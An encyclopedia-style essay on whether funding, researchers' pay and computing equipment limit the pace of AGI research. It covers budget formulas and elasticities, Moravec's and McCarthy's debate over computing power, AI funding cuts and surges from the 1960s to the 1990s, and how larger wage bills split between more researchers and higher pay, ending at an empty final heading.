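# Funding as a limit on the pace of AGI research: researchers' pay and equipment

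## What AI research spends money on, and when money is the limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Research toward it needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, both of which cost money. More money would bring AGI sooner only if it led to more people or computing power, and only if the research was short of what was added.

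The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People have never agreed on what it means. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Observers largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) presents this dispute as typical of the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions.

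The field also has no agreed measure of progress. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind found no clear framework for measuring it and proposed comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead offers a single percentage score, with a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. People who study the pace of research over decades use cruder measures. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while measures built from benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) doubled about every two and a half to three years. The choice of measure can therefore change the answer to whether money speeds up AI research.

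### The research budget

In its simplest form, a laboratory's research budget is

*B* = *wL* + *rK*

where *L* is the number of researchers, *w* the average yearly cost of employing one, *K* the amount of computing power, which the field calls compute, and *r* its price. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same sum as the cost that an AI company tries to keep down for a given amount of research. A convenient unit for *K* is the chip-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million a year, pays $500,000 for each researcher and $2 for each chip-hour. Ten researchers take half the money. The other half buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 285 chips running day and night.

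For many laboratories, *r* is an actual rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Using chips also has a cost for a company that owns them, because they age, consume electricity, and might have been used by a paying customer instead.

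Real company accounts don't fit the formula neatly. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent $142 million on compute for research and development and $48 million on staff, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. But the staff figure covers everyone on the payroll, and the company's total expenses were $314 million. The formula also leaves out data, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists as a possible bottleneck in AI research, along with labour and several kinds of compute.

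A research budget can grow without buying any more research. Cunningham and colleagues split the growth of research spending into growth in prices and growth in what the money buys. If the price of a chip-hour in the example rose 60%, from $2 to $3.20, the laboratory would need another $3 million a year to buy the same amount of computing. The cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose by as much in a year, according to the data firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

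AI companies use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. They run experiments, mostly at small scale, to test ideas before committing to them. This category also includes models that are never released and the generation of text for training later models. A final training run is the long computation that produces a model for release. Inference is running the finished model to answer customers' requests.

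The final training run is a small part of research spending, though outsiders tend to think of it as the main expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of that on final runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The estimates have wide error bars, and the three companies may not be typical, but the published cost of training a model is clearly a poor guide to the cost of finding out how to train it.

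Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Serving customers competes with research for the same chips, but it also brings in revenue that a company can use to buy more chips later. Its effect on research therefore depends a good deal on how far ahead one looks.

### A test for whether money is the limit

Economists call an input a binding constraint when more of it would speed things up and more of the other inputs alone would do little. The idea comes from the study of poor countries. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani (2021) give the example of Ghana, which greatly expanded its schooling after 1970 while its income per head stagnated. They use the case to show that more of one input need not help if another is missing. In their account, an input binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs it works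 with, so showing that researchers or chips are the limit requires comparing each with the other inputs.

Funding limits the pace of research if one more dollar would buy something that speeds up progress. An extra dollar may buy no additional research if it only raises the pay of a researcher who would have done the same work anyway. It may also buy another hour on a chip without speeding up progress, if the researchers first need a new idea.

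Whether money is the limit also depends on whether we consider one laboratory or the whole field. A single laboratory can nearly always get more chips by outbidding a rival, but the rival then has fewer, and the field as a whole gains nothing until factories make more.

Santos and Hani, following the economist Ricardo Hausmann and colleagues, look for four signs that an input is a binding constraint on growth: its price is high, growth increases when it becomes more plentiful, people make an effort to work around the shortage, and activities that need little of it do better than those that need a lot.

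With the test in hand, it becomes possible to separate three situations in which researchers make much the same complaint.

Some research groups cannot afford the computing power that is for sale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At $2 per chip-hour, another $10,000 would buy a university group 5,000 chip-hours, far too few to move the market price. Money is therefore the limit for such groups, at least for experiments that need more than four chips.

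Other groups have money and still run short of people or chips. Nvidia designs the GPUs that most of the industry wants, yet Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, struggles to get enough of them. Catanzaro told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, that the chief executive's answer is "those are sold". His team has put its effort into models that need fewer chips, the kind of workaround that Santos and Hani look for. Nvidia could turn a customer away and keep the chips, but a larger research budget would not create any more of them in the meantime.

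A field can also have ample money and spend most of it on one approach. In 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, noticed that the company's Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts that Dai wanted to build AI that understood images better, concluded that Google would not spare the compute, and left to found a company. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described pressure on researchers at top laboratories to work on language models, since those who do not may get no chips. More money for such a laboratory might only fund more work on language models.

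Most of that evidence comes from people who quit, and their later careers weaken it somewhat. Anna Goldie, another former Google researcher, raised $335 million for a new company and found about as much compute outside Google as it had offered her to stay. Investors will sometimes fund work that a large company neglects.

None of these situations is permanent. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, October 2026) reported growing fear among the lenders who finance the boom. If they pull back, companies that have lacked chips could run short of cash.

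### Level, timing and allocation

Two programmes with the same yearly total, or level, of funding can fare very differently. Timing matters because interruptions set research back. In 2024 a large training run led Google to halt some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned the work, Dai told the Los Angeles Times. Money also takes time to turn into computing capacity, because data centres take years to build. Arcee, a start-up, had secured both capital and computing capacity from a partner, but it lost the deal when the partner's data centre ran late, according to the Hindustan Times article.

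Allocation means who gets the money and for what. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, then less than two years later cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project. Shazeer left for OpenAI soon afterwards. This is not evidence that Google was spending too little overall.

### The elasticity of progress to funding

The test of one more dollar gives a yes-or-no answer, but it is usually more useful to know how much difference the money makes. Elasticity measures this. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of progress to funding is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research funding rises by 1%.

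If funding for the whole field rose by 10% and salaries and chip prices rose by 5% in response, laboratories would get only about 5% more people and compute. If that made progress about 3% faster, the elasticity of progress with respect to funding would be 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. This is the product of two elasticities, 0.5 for the step from money to people and compute, and 0.6 for the step from those to progress. If 0.3 also held for large changes, halving the field's funding would slow progress by about 19%, and ten years' work would take a little over twelve.

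If a 1% change in funding changes the pace of progress by close to 0%, money is not the limit, whereas a 1% change in pace means that progress moves in step with funding. This response can depend on the size of the change, so a field that barely slows after a 10% cut might collapse after a 90% cut. It can also differ between the short run and the long run. The supply of chips and trained people is fixed when funding suddenly rises, but over five or ten years manufacturers can build factories and universities can train students.

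### What counts as evidence

The longest record is historical and includes the AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest. Funders tend to leave when results disappoint, so a slump in both does not show which caused the other. The slump in results may not even be visible, since Douglas and Verstyuk found that the winters they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 do not stand out in their long-run comparison of inputs and output.

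Company accounts show how much was spent but rarely what it was spent on. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are based on press reports and do not separate staff costs from other expenses. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI systems that help with research.

Wages and prices can show scarcity directly, provided that a market sets them. Google Brain, one of Google's two former AI laboratories, once gave its researchers credits to buy chip time at an internal price that rose and fell with demand. Where managers allocate chips by priority, outsiders have no such price to observe. Santos and Hani warn that under rationing, even observable prices may be meaningless.

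In 2022, CSET, a Georgetown University centre, asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States what they would buy first if their project's budget doubled (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). About 52% would hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. According to CSET's summary, heavy users of compute chose it more often. The answers predate ChatGPT, and what people would buy is only half of the test of one more dollar.

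Economic estimates use a formula to link people and compute to research output. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate the elasticity of output to compute at 0.20, meaning that 10% more compute yields about 2% more output, but they inferred this from the payroll share at American research organisations in general. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from four AI companies. One version of their model implied that compute and researchers replace each other easily, and another implied that they hardly do so at all. They also had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final training runs that year at only a tenth of its research and development compute, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training.

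## Budgets, computers and the pace of AI research, 1956 to the 1990s

From 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, until the 1990s, researchers depended heavily on government money and worked on computers that were very weak by later standards. Progress was slow and uneven. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the weak computers and, ultimately, the budgets that paid for them. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and once Moravec's adviser, thought the field was short of ideas.

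### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that general computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. Over the same period, the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he estimated was roughly the brainpower of an insect.

According to Moravec, the reason is that AI projects bought ever cheaper machines. In the 1950s a handful of AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government kept up moderate support for AI in case it suddenly succeeded. Military research funding fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and the main laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing PDP-10 computers. The manufacturer gave Stanford's laboratory a slightly faster one. Funding recovered somewhat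 in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | PDP-6 | $10 million | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

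Prices up to the late 1980s come from Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, and the rest comes from the longer paper. The first row is approximate because the two sources differ on the 1960s. In the longer paper, AI groups paid a few million dollars for a machine in that decade.

The arithmetic behind the stall is simple. If a field spends *H* on computers, divides the money among *N* machines and pays *c* for each MIPS, the power of each machine is

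*P* = *H* / (*N* × *c*)

Between the mid-1960s and 1990, *c* fell roughly 10,000-fold. Spending per machine, *H*/*N*, fell by about the same factor, so *P* did not change. Had spending per machine held steady, each machine would have become roughly 10,000 times faster.

Spending per machine can fall because a field has less money or because it buys more machines. Moravec named both causes in *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to a chart of AI computers, but gave no totals for either. This is a serious gap because only the first cause is a shortage of funds. For example, a laboratory that spent $1 million on one PDP-10 in the 1970s and another $1 million on ten Vaxes in the early 1980s would have had no budget cut and ten times the computing power, yet none of its programs would have run any faster. Its researchers would also have spent less time waiting for a shared machine. The size of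 the largest experiment stalled, while the total amount of computing in the field grew.

Moravec thought habit also played a part. Many researchers felt the early machines should have been powerful enough, so they didn't press for better ones.

Computer chess avoided the stall. From 1960 onwards, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored it, some of them by donating time on their best machines, because a winning program brought publicity. Chess programs improved from a rating of about 800 in 1956, far below a competent amateur, to over 2700 in 1997, the level of a world champion. Moravec credited a few good ideas, such as stored openings and endings and better scoring of positions, but especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions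 a second. Moravec rated its speed at 3 million MIPS, though only for chess.

Computer chess is the closest this history comes to a comparison group, since it belonged to the same field in the same decades and differed mainly in its access to computers. The comparison is imperfect because chess also has fixed rules and clear scoring, and its prestige attracted talented programmers as well as sponsors.

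After 1990 the price of a typical AI machine stopped falling and its power rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have needed almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

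The timing fits Moravec's argument, but faster computers were not the only change. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran at about 115 MIPS, but it had also been trained on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec also does not attribute the improvement to more generous funding. It came from the computer industry, which sold faster machines at prices that AI groups could already afford. The 1990s are therefore good evidence that computing power had been scarce, but weaker evidence about what extra money would have achieved in the 1970s.

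### Missing ideas or missing machines

Moravec first made the argument while McCarthy was his adviser. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he reported that a PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to apply one simple filter to a picture of 256 by 256 points. From timings like this, he estimated that existing computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He argued that the shortage of computing power forced researchers to look for computational shortcuts that might not exist. Santos and Hani look for such workarounds as one sign of a binding constraint. Moravec compared the situation to early aviation, where designers could best refine their wings after they had an engine strong enough to get off the ground.

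Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled working out in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme might close the gap in about ten years, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear to him that nobody would fund such an effort.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough for human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough, but conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

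He also proposed a way to test whether researchers lacked only speed. If they already had a method for computer vision, they could run it slowly and show that it worked. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

This objection weakens Moravec's claim that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. It does less to weaken the claim that research needed faster machines, because finding a method takes many attempts, and a hundred runs of 44 hours each would have occupied a PDP-10 for six months. Moravec made a related argument in the essay, that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and improve on the ones that worked.

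Neither McCarthy nor Moravec changed his position much. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec accepted that such a view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", since human eyes and ears handle megabytes of raw data every second.

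Chess came closer to settling the question in Moravec's favour. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy predicted that master-level play would require programs to recognise the patterns that human players see, as well as search better through possible moves. Deep Blue won largely by searching faster, as its builders said. McCarthy later replied that such programs substitute computation for understanding, and he compared the contest to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. His complaint is fair if the aim is to understand intelligence, but Moravec was right about chess if the aim is to build a machine that can do the task.

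### Which computers mattered

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether the theory was that the median researcher's computer set the pace of AI, or the largest one available to any AI researcher. If the median mattered, funders could speed up AI by giving a few researchers supercomputers and firing the rest. If the largest mattered, Moravec had to show that it had stalled too, and Hanson believed that AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers built from thousands of small processors working in parallel, before 1990.

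Moravec replied that only a few exceptional areas had supercomputers. Nearly all of the machines were at national laboratories, where they were used to design nuclear weapons, or at the National Security Agency, where they were used to break codes. The Cray and Control Data machines that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. The few millions spent on AI over decades, even if pooled, would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep.

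A few AI laboratories got Connection Machines but hardly used them. The processors were arranged in a grid and communicated slowly, so the machines suited only problems with a similar structure. Moravec spent a sabbatical in 1992 at the manufacturer, Thinking Machines, trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto a 4,096-processor model. He tried half a dozen approaches but never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation gave 20, so two workstations would have done as well for far less money. A later model was more flexible, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford.

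Moravec had seen the same thing happen with special computers for robot vision. They took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary machines offered the same power for less money. Lisp machines, built to run the main programming language of American AI research, lost out in a similar way in 1987, when general-purpose workstations overtook them. Buying processors in these years did not always give researchers much usable computing power.

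Moravec calculated that taking the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power by 100. This would give them a lead of about seven years, since a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings and computer power was then doubling yearly. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the remaining researchers would still be better off, because a hundredth of the researchers would share a tenth of the money, giving each ten times as much.

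Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power determined the pace of research under the conditions of the time. He and Hanson then discussed trading staff for machines. Hanson said this called for a production function, a formula linking research output to people and computing power.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in fields such as chess and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected computers to hold them back. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec had picked only the cases that fitted his theory.

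The history of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, supports Hanson here. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. The early systems turned out to be hard to update and could not learn. When given unusual inputs, they made absurd mistakes that a faster computer would not have prevented.

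Moravec replied that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. His paper contains a better answer, though he did not use it against Hanson. At the end of the 1980s, programs for reading printed text ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built descriptions of the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In that case more computing power made it easier to supply the missing knowledge, so a shortage of computers could partly explain a field's lack of knowledge.

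### Cuts and surges as natural experiments

Large shifts in AI funding look like good natural experiments, meaning changes that researchers did not arrange but can use as if they had. The best evidence comes from shifts caused more by war, politics or foreign rivalry than by research results, because disappointing results often lead to cuts.

The US government began funding machine translation in earnest in 1954, mainly to read Russian. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The government had spent about $20 million on the work by then. It cut funding drastically after the report, and much of the research stopped. The committee had recommended continued support for practical aids to translators and for basic research on language.

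Disappointing results caused this cut, so it is poor evidence of what more funding could have achieved. The years before it are more informative. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec acknowledged that automatic translation had received national-scale funding in the 1960s, but said that even this money could not close the gap in computing power. Whether the obstacle was computing power or an understanding of language, a bigger budget would probably not have removed it. By the late 1990s programs could translate, on machines hundreds of times faster than those of the 1960s. Continuous funding in between might have achieved little, although it would have kept trained people in the field.

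In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the country's AI research, for which he charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. His 1973 report approved of automation and of computer models of the brain, but harshly criticized the work between those two areas, on robots and general problem-solving. Support for AI research then ended at most British universities, and the work continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. A total for the money withdrawn is hard to find.

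AI's results were only one reason for the British funding cut. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about costs, and Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) reports that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Quarrels within Edinburgh's AI department had helped to prompt the review. Because the British cut had these other causes, it is a somewhat better test of how funding affects the pace of research than the American cut of 1966.

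Lighthill's view of computing power was nearly the opposite of Moravec's. He thought that the combinatorial explosion, the rapid multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows, would cancel out the gains from faster machines. If a program must choose among ten options at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. The mathematics is sound, but a few more steps can greatly improve a program's performance, as they later did in chess.

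McCarthy rejected Lighthill's conclusions in his 1974 review, but he also listed what he saw as AI's real failings. He complained that some programs did something new without anyone explaining how, and that some colleagues promised too much for their general theories. He also said that nobody had found a fully general way to represent knowledge in a computer. He did not list a lack of money or computing power, even though he was defending the field against a report that threatened its funding.

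The effect of the cut on British research is disputed. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, but he was not a neutral judge. In the same year Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In 1983 the government launched Alvey, a £350 million computing programme that included AI. By then many British groups had been short of money for about a decade. The cut probably had less effect on AI worldwide, because American laboratories continued to work on the same problems.

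**American military funding in the 1970s.** In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, gave leading AI researchers millions of dollars to spend much as they liked. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose. By 1974 money for AI projects was hard to find. Moravec blames the decline on the end of the Vietnam War, which, like the amendment, came from outside the field. Some cuts, however, followed disappointing results. In 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon because the university's speech recogniser understood words only in a particular order.

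In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh argued that the field neither shrank nor slowed in these years. It should have done one or the other if funding had set the overall pace. He reports that membership of SIGART, the main professional group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Douglas and Verstyuk's finding that the winters do not stand out in long-run data supports his argument.

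Society membership measures interest, though, and people can join without making any discoveries. Haigh's numbers are also compatible with Moravec's account. The cuts fell on the largest laboratories, which had the best computers, while the number of people in the field nearly tripled. Having more researchers and less money for the biggest machines would keep each program near 1 MIPS.

Funding then recovered, for reasons that had little to do with AI's recent results. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project, a very large national programme to build a new kind of computer for AI, and the US government saw it as a challenge like Sputnik. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI software from 1983 to 1993. Its planners wanted a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. By 1985 it had spent $100 million and was supporting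 92 projects at 60 institutions.

The programme did not reach its goal, which people inside it blamed on poor integration, organisation and communication. In 1987 Jack Schwarz, the new director of the responsible office, made deep cuts to the AI part because he did not think AI was the next important technology. Several narrower projects did well. The autonomous vehicle programme and its sister project at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later driverless cars. DART, a logistics planner introduced in 1991, had by one estimate repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

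Because a foreign rival prompted the initiative, it is the best of these experiments, and it counts against the idea that AI in the 1980s needed only much more money. It is weaker evidence against Moravec's view than it first appears, because the planned machine would have run at 10,000 MIPS and he put the human brain at about 100 million MIPS. On his figures, it would have fallen short by a factor of 10,000 even if every part had worked. He also recalled that AI groups had only modest sums for computers even with the better funding of the early 1980s, so the typical program stayed at about 1 MIPS through the most expensive AI programme the US government had yet run. Much of the shortage that policy could have fixed was therefore due to how the money was allocated, though the 1987 cut makes it impossible to know what ten years of steady support for AI software would have produced.

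The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals. In the 1998 commentary, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch told Moravec that the project had emphasised speed, measured in logical inferences per second, and that not much had come of it. Duch took this as a sign that speed was necessary but far from sufficient. This kind of speed suited programs that reason by formal logic, and the project's money and hardware could not make up for choosing the wrong approach. Its failure is weak evidence about the learning programs that benefited most from faster computers in the 1990s.

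### What funding agencies could have changed

Another of Moravec's correspondents, David Villa, asked why nobody bought a $20 million supercomputer for AI. Moravec answered that the full cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people thought it would pay off. He was not campaigning for it either, because extra money raises computing power only in proportion to the sum spent, while waiting raises it exponentially. If the price of computing halves every year, as it was doing in the late 1990s, a project with ten times the budget reaches a given level of power only a little over three years early. In the 1960s and 1970s, when prices took two years to halve, the lead would have been between six and seven years.

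In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation for the field as a whole. He estimated that human-level AI would need at least about 100 trillion operations a second, and expected the world's best supercomputers to reach that speed between 2004 and 2008. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for such machines, depending on funding, and that the wait would be shorter if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do.

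In this account, funders have much more control over how long AI laboratories' computers lag behind the best in the world than over how fast the best ones are. Bostrom noted that the US government was paying $94 million for a machine only twice as fast as the leading one of 1997. He also blamed hardware for the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s, but he quoted Moravec as his source, so his agreement is not independent evidence.

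Computers reached the expected speeds on time. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. But AI researchers were not the ones using such machines, so McCarthy could not have taken the lack of a breakthrough as support for his view. Moravec wrote that several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations a second in 2004, but none was available for robotics. Virginia Tech had built one that year from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. At that price, 100 trillion operations a second would have cost about $60 million, a small fraction of what the Strategic Computing Initiative had spent.

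## Salaries: whether more money brings more researchers

When the money for researchers' pay doubles, employers can hire twice as many people, pay the same people twice as much, or do something in between. The economist Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, wrote spending on researchers (the *wL* of the research budget) as *E* = *N* × *w*, the number of researchers times their average wage. *E* can therefore rise without any change in *N* if *w* rises.

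### How a larger wage bill splits

The split depends on the elasticity of supply, written η (the Greek letter eta). It is the percentage by which the number of people offering to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. If η is the same at every level of pay, then

*N* = *A* × *w*^η

where *A* is a constant that reflects the size of the pool. Multiplying both sides by *w* gives the wage bill:

*E* = *w* × *N* = *A* × *w*^(1+η)

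If *E* doubles, pay rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+η)) and the number of researchers by a factor of 2^(η/(1+η)), which multiply to 2.

| η | Researchers | Pay per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 1.59 | × 1.26 |
| Very large | × 2 | × 1 |

Suppose a field employs 10,000 researchers at $500,000 each, and its $5 billion wage bill doubles. If η is 0.5, the field ends up with 12,600 researchers earning about $794,000 each. Adding those 2,600 researchers costs $5 billion, or $1.9 million each, because the original 10,000 also get the raise. If η is 2, the same increase adds 5,900 researchers at a cost of about $850,000 each.

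The formula assumes that everybody's pay rises together. An employer that could raise pay only for new hires would get more people for the same money. The formula also counts only the number of researchers, and the people a raise attracts may be less able than those already there.

The value of η depends on whether it is measured for one laboratory, for AI research or for science as a whole. One laboratory can hire from its rivals, so a modest raise may bring it many people. The whole field can draw only on neighbouring subjects such as mathematics, physics and software engineering, and science as a whole must wait for students to graduate or researchers to arrive from abroad.

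### What government science budgets bought

The best-known estimate of the effect, Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), covers American science in general. Goolsbee compared federal spending on research and development (R&D) with the wages of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. He found that federal spending raised those wages significantly, especially in work close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most R&D spending is salaries, so when wages rise the same money buys less research, and conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so government funding crowded out some private research.

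Those percentages imply a rough value for η. If salaries were the only cost, an estimate that ignored wage increases would be too high by a fraction 1/η, so an error of 30 to 50% would put η between 2 and 3.3. If salaries were 60% of spending and other prices did not move, η would be between 0.8 and 1.6. Either way, the extra money still bought between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the research it seemed to buy.

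A weakness in Goolsbee's evidence is that a defence build-up also creates jobs for engineers who make weapons rather than design them, which could raise the same wages.

Romer began with the extreme case where η is zero. He argued that for twenty years the US government had subsidised firms' demand for scientists, through tax credits and grants, without asking whether universities would train more of them. He also had reason to think students would respond weakly to pay. His research assistant requested information from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none revealed what their graduates earned, even after a second request, while seven of ten business schools sent salary figures at once.

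Romer therefore wanted the government to subsidise the supply of scientists and engineers. He suggested grants to universities for raising the share of undergraduates who take science and engineering degrees, and a new, well-funded fellowship for graduate students. A larger supply holds pay down, so existing research budgets can also hire more people.

Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, explains that studies comparing subsidised firms with others can miss the wage rise Goolsbee described, because wages may rise at both. But he doubts that the supply of researchers is ever completely fixed, particularly in a country that admits people from abroad. The United States had 5.3 researchers for every thousand workers in 1981 and 9.2 in 2017, while South Korea went from 6.3 in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018. As evidence that training helps, he cites Toivanen and Väänänen's finding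 that three new technical universities in Finland raised Finnish inventors' US patents by about 20%.

Higher pay is less likely to bring in more researchers in the short run. Bound and Morales (2016) note in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* that economists have long expected the supply of scientists and engineers to respond slowly, because it can grow only as more people complete degrees. Postrel remarked about Goolsbee's result, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, that lawyers and journalists cannot simply become electrical engineers when the pay improves. Romer estimated that a doctorate costs four to eight years of earnings, on top of a first degree.

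A sudden rise in funding can end before the people it attracted have finished training. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003, growing by about 15% a year. Supporters of the increase in Congress had asked for a doubling over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. The budget then stayed roughly flat in dollars, so inflation reduced its value. A student who began a doctorate in 1999 because of the boom would have finished around the time it ended, or later.

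Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the surge in funding and the slowdown after it caused substantial adjustment problems in the market for researchers. They also found that the surge failed to fix the poor career prospects that deter young people from science. They say that more and larger grants produce more research, but that when an agency then cuts the number of awards, applicants send in several proposals each and overload the reviewers. They recommended smooth growth, with bridging funds to protect researchers from sudden changes. Among equally good applicants, they would favour the younger ones, who have more years left to use what they learn.

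### Pay at the AI companies

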